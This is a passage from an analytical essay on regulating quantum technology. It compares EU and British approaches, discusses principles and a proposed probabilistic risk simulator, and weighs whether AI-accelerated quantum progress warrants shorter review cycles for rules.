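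The purchasing rule could help with this. Governments are likely to be important early customers, so they could require suppliers to share test results or make equipment easy to modify, and change these conditions from one contract to the next. As proposed, the rule is mainly about who owns the supplier. That reduces dependence on foreign companies but leaves public buyers with fewer alternatives, whereas Collingridge would have wanted them to keep several. *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports broad industry support, with early complaints about other matters, including materials and components.

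### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In 2024 Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee that advised ministers on new technologies, recommended regulating particular applications of quantum technology in proportion to their risks. Ministers broadly agreed, and Britain has not proposed a general quantum law. Under this approach, the medicines regulator would treat a brain scanner with quantum sensors as a medical device, and the data protection regulator would deal with a sensor that reveals what people are doing behind a wall.

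Sector regulators already have legal powers and staff, and relying on them avoids having to decide whether a product is "quantum" enough for a special regime. French officials are still arguing over a similar question, what counts as a nanomaterial. However, a regulator that looks only at medical devices may not notice that a sensor used in them is also spreading through policing. Each regulator also has to find its own experts despite a worldwide shortage of quantum specialists.

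Britain made an exception for exports, adopting the common thresholds in April 2024. In practice its position is close to the EU's, because the proposed Quantum Act would also leave most risks from the use of quantum products to existing law. But Britain presents this as a regulatory policy, while the EU has mostly focused on building an industry.

### Lessons and principles

Gary Marchant, who helped popularise the pacing problem, and colleagues at Arizona State University have looked for lessons for quantum technology in the history of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Biotechnology is the most useful comparison for deciding whether quantum needs its own rules. In 1986 the United States divided oversight of biotechnology products among existing agencies according to how the products were used. The EU wrote separate laws for genetically modified organisms, and in 2018 its highest court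 ruled that these laws covered organisms made with newer methods of gene editing. A law that defines its subject by technique can apply early, but it may later treat similar products differently because of how they were made.

The legal scholar Mauritz Kop has argued since 2021 for a specific legal and ethical framework for quantum technology that builds on the rules for AI. In 2024 he and colleagues published ten principles for responsible quantum innovation, grouped under safeguarding against risks, engaging the people affected and advancing the technology. The principles cover issues such as information security, malicious use and unequal access. Kettemann also mentions an OECD recommendation, a shared vision from the G7 countries and principles from the World Economic Forum.

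Principles take little effort to write, and they can give researchers and funders a common list of things to consider. But most of these would apply to any powerful technology, and they often conflict in practice. For example, export controls guard against malicious use by restricting access, but this widens the gap between countries with and without quantum computers. Principles alone don't settle which aim should take priority or who should decide. The Arizona State laboratory studies suggest that principles work best when someone raises them with researchers while there is still a decision to make.

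### How the Quantum Risk Simulator would work

*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* offers something closer to a procedure. It proposes a Quantum Risk Simulator, an online platform that would show risks as changing ranges of probability instead of fixed categories such as "high-risk". It would work roughly like this:

1. The software continuously collects research papers, experimental results, industry reports and changes in regulation.
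2. A model turns this material into a probability distribution for each risk, covering how likely the harm is and how severe.
3. The model separates kinds of uncertainty: randomness in the system itself, gaps in people's knowledge, and possible faults in the model.
4. Officials, engineers and companies see the results as charts and try out different regulatory responses.
5. New evidence arrives, the model updates its estimates, and machine learning looks for patterns that might improve them.
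6. People evaluate the simulator itself periodically, and a board of scientists, ethicists, policymakers, companies and civil society groups oversees it.

The paper gives no formula for the fifth step, but the standard one is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an event by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2032 at 10 per cent and another at 2 per cent. A laboratory then reports an advance in error correction that both consider five times as likely if there will be such a machine by then. The first expert's odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36 per cent. The second's rise from 1:49 to 5:49, about 9 per cent.

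If a safeguard costs 30 and would prevent a harm of 400, it is worth buying whenever the probability of that harm is above 7.5 per cent. The two experts disagreed about buying it before the announcement and agree afterwards, even though one still thinks the machine is four times as likely as the other does. An official can make this decision without a precise forecast, and a good simulator could show that.

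But the factor of five and the starting probabilities came from judgement. Most quantum risks have no record of past cases from which to estimate them. Companies would lobby over these inputs, as they do over the wording of rules, and a machine-learning model might make the disputed assumptions harder to find. The simulator could reduce detection time, but nothing in its design obliges an authority to act when a probability rises.

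Nobody appears to have tried the simulator. The paper calls it "an imaginative blueprint rather than a prescriptive tool" and reports no prototype. An inexpensive test would be to give a simple version the qubit estimates published from 2012 to 2019 and see whether it predicts the later fall in the estimates. That would at least show whether it does better than asking a few experts every year.

### Whether quantum physics helps regulators think

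Without the analogy to quantum uncertainty, the paper's simulator would still use probability ranges, update them and distinguish kinds of uncertainty, as weather forecasters and financial risk managers already do. The paper suggests applying the design to AI and geoengineering, neither of which depends on quantum uncertainty.

The randomness of qubits also has little to do with the uncertainty that matters to policy, which is when someone will build a quantum computer that can break encryption. Although each measurement is random, repeated runs can make it nearly certain that a message will be decrypted. If each run of a code-breaking algorithm has an even chance of success, the chance that ten runs all fail is 1 in 1,024.

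The paper's second comparison is better. It likens regulating a technology to measuring a quantum system, because both change the thing they act on. Regulation does change technology, which is a good reason to expect forecasts to go wrong once a rule takes effect. But Collingridge had already made this point with energy planners whose demand forecasts helped create the demand. The analogy may be useful for interesting physicists in regulation, but the proposal would be just as strong without it.

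### Whether quantum technology needs its own rules

Sceptics think that quantum ethics is repeating the mistakes of nanotechnology ethics by believing extravagant promises and overstating how new the problems are. Nguyen's account of quantum hype partly supports this criticism. Stories about curing cancer and breaking the internet circulate together, and both distract from the fact that engineers are still struggling to keep qubits stable.

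Many of the supposedly new problems with quantum technology look familiar. A sensor that sees through walls raises questions that surveillance law already covers in some form, and concentrated ownership of quantum computers is a problem for competition law. If a quantum computer helped someone design a toxic chemical, existing bans on chemical weapons would still apply. Anyone who proposes a quantum-specific rule should explain what these laws would miss.

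The sceptics are less convincing if they conclude that governments should wait. Nanotechnology ethics went wrong by giving too much attention to remote possibilities while regulators lacked basic information about materials already on sale, not by starting early. For quantum technology, the equivalent information includes who is building which machines, how well the machines perform and what customers use them for. Export authorities already collect some of this for national security, but nobody has an obvious duty to collect it for other purposes.

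### Quantum computing combined with AI

Another argument against waiting is that AI may speed up quantum computing, and quantum computers may in turn speed up AI. If so, a rule-making process fast enough for either technology alone could be too slow for both together. The evidence for these two effects is very uneven.

AI already helps people build quantum computers. In 2024 Google researchers published AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum processor. On data from Google's Sycamore processor, it made about 6 per cent fewer errors than the most accurate earlier method, which was impractically slow, and about 30 per cent fewer than a faster one. AlphaQubit was also too slow to correct errors in a superconducting processor as it ran. AI models have since become much better at mathematics and algorithm design, as the attack on HAWK showed, so they could plausibly also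 reduce the number of qubits needed to break encryption.

It is reasonable to expect AI to speed up progress in quantum computing, but there is much less evidence that quantum computers will speed up AI. Training a large model means processing huge amounts of ordinary data, and loading that data into qubits can use up the time that a quantum algorithm saves. Some proposed quantum methods for machine learning have theoretical advantages on specially constructed problems, but that falls well short of training a frontier model faster or more cheaply than ordinary chips can. A feedback loop in which each technology accelerates the other is therefore speculative.

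The possibility that AI will speed up quantum development is a good argument for shorter review periods. If AI halved the time engineers need to build a given machine, an export threshold or encryption deadline reviewed every four years would be as out of date as one reviewed every eight years at the old pace. It is a weaker argument for a general quantum law, because AI-assisted progress does not make it easier to list the uses of quantum computers that are still unknown. Triggers for reviewing particular rules would be more useful. For example, governments could agree in advance to review export thresholds whenever error rates improve by a set amount.
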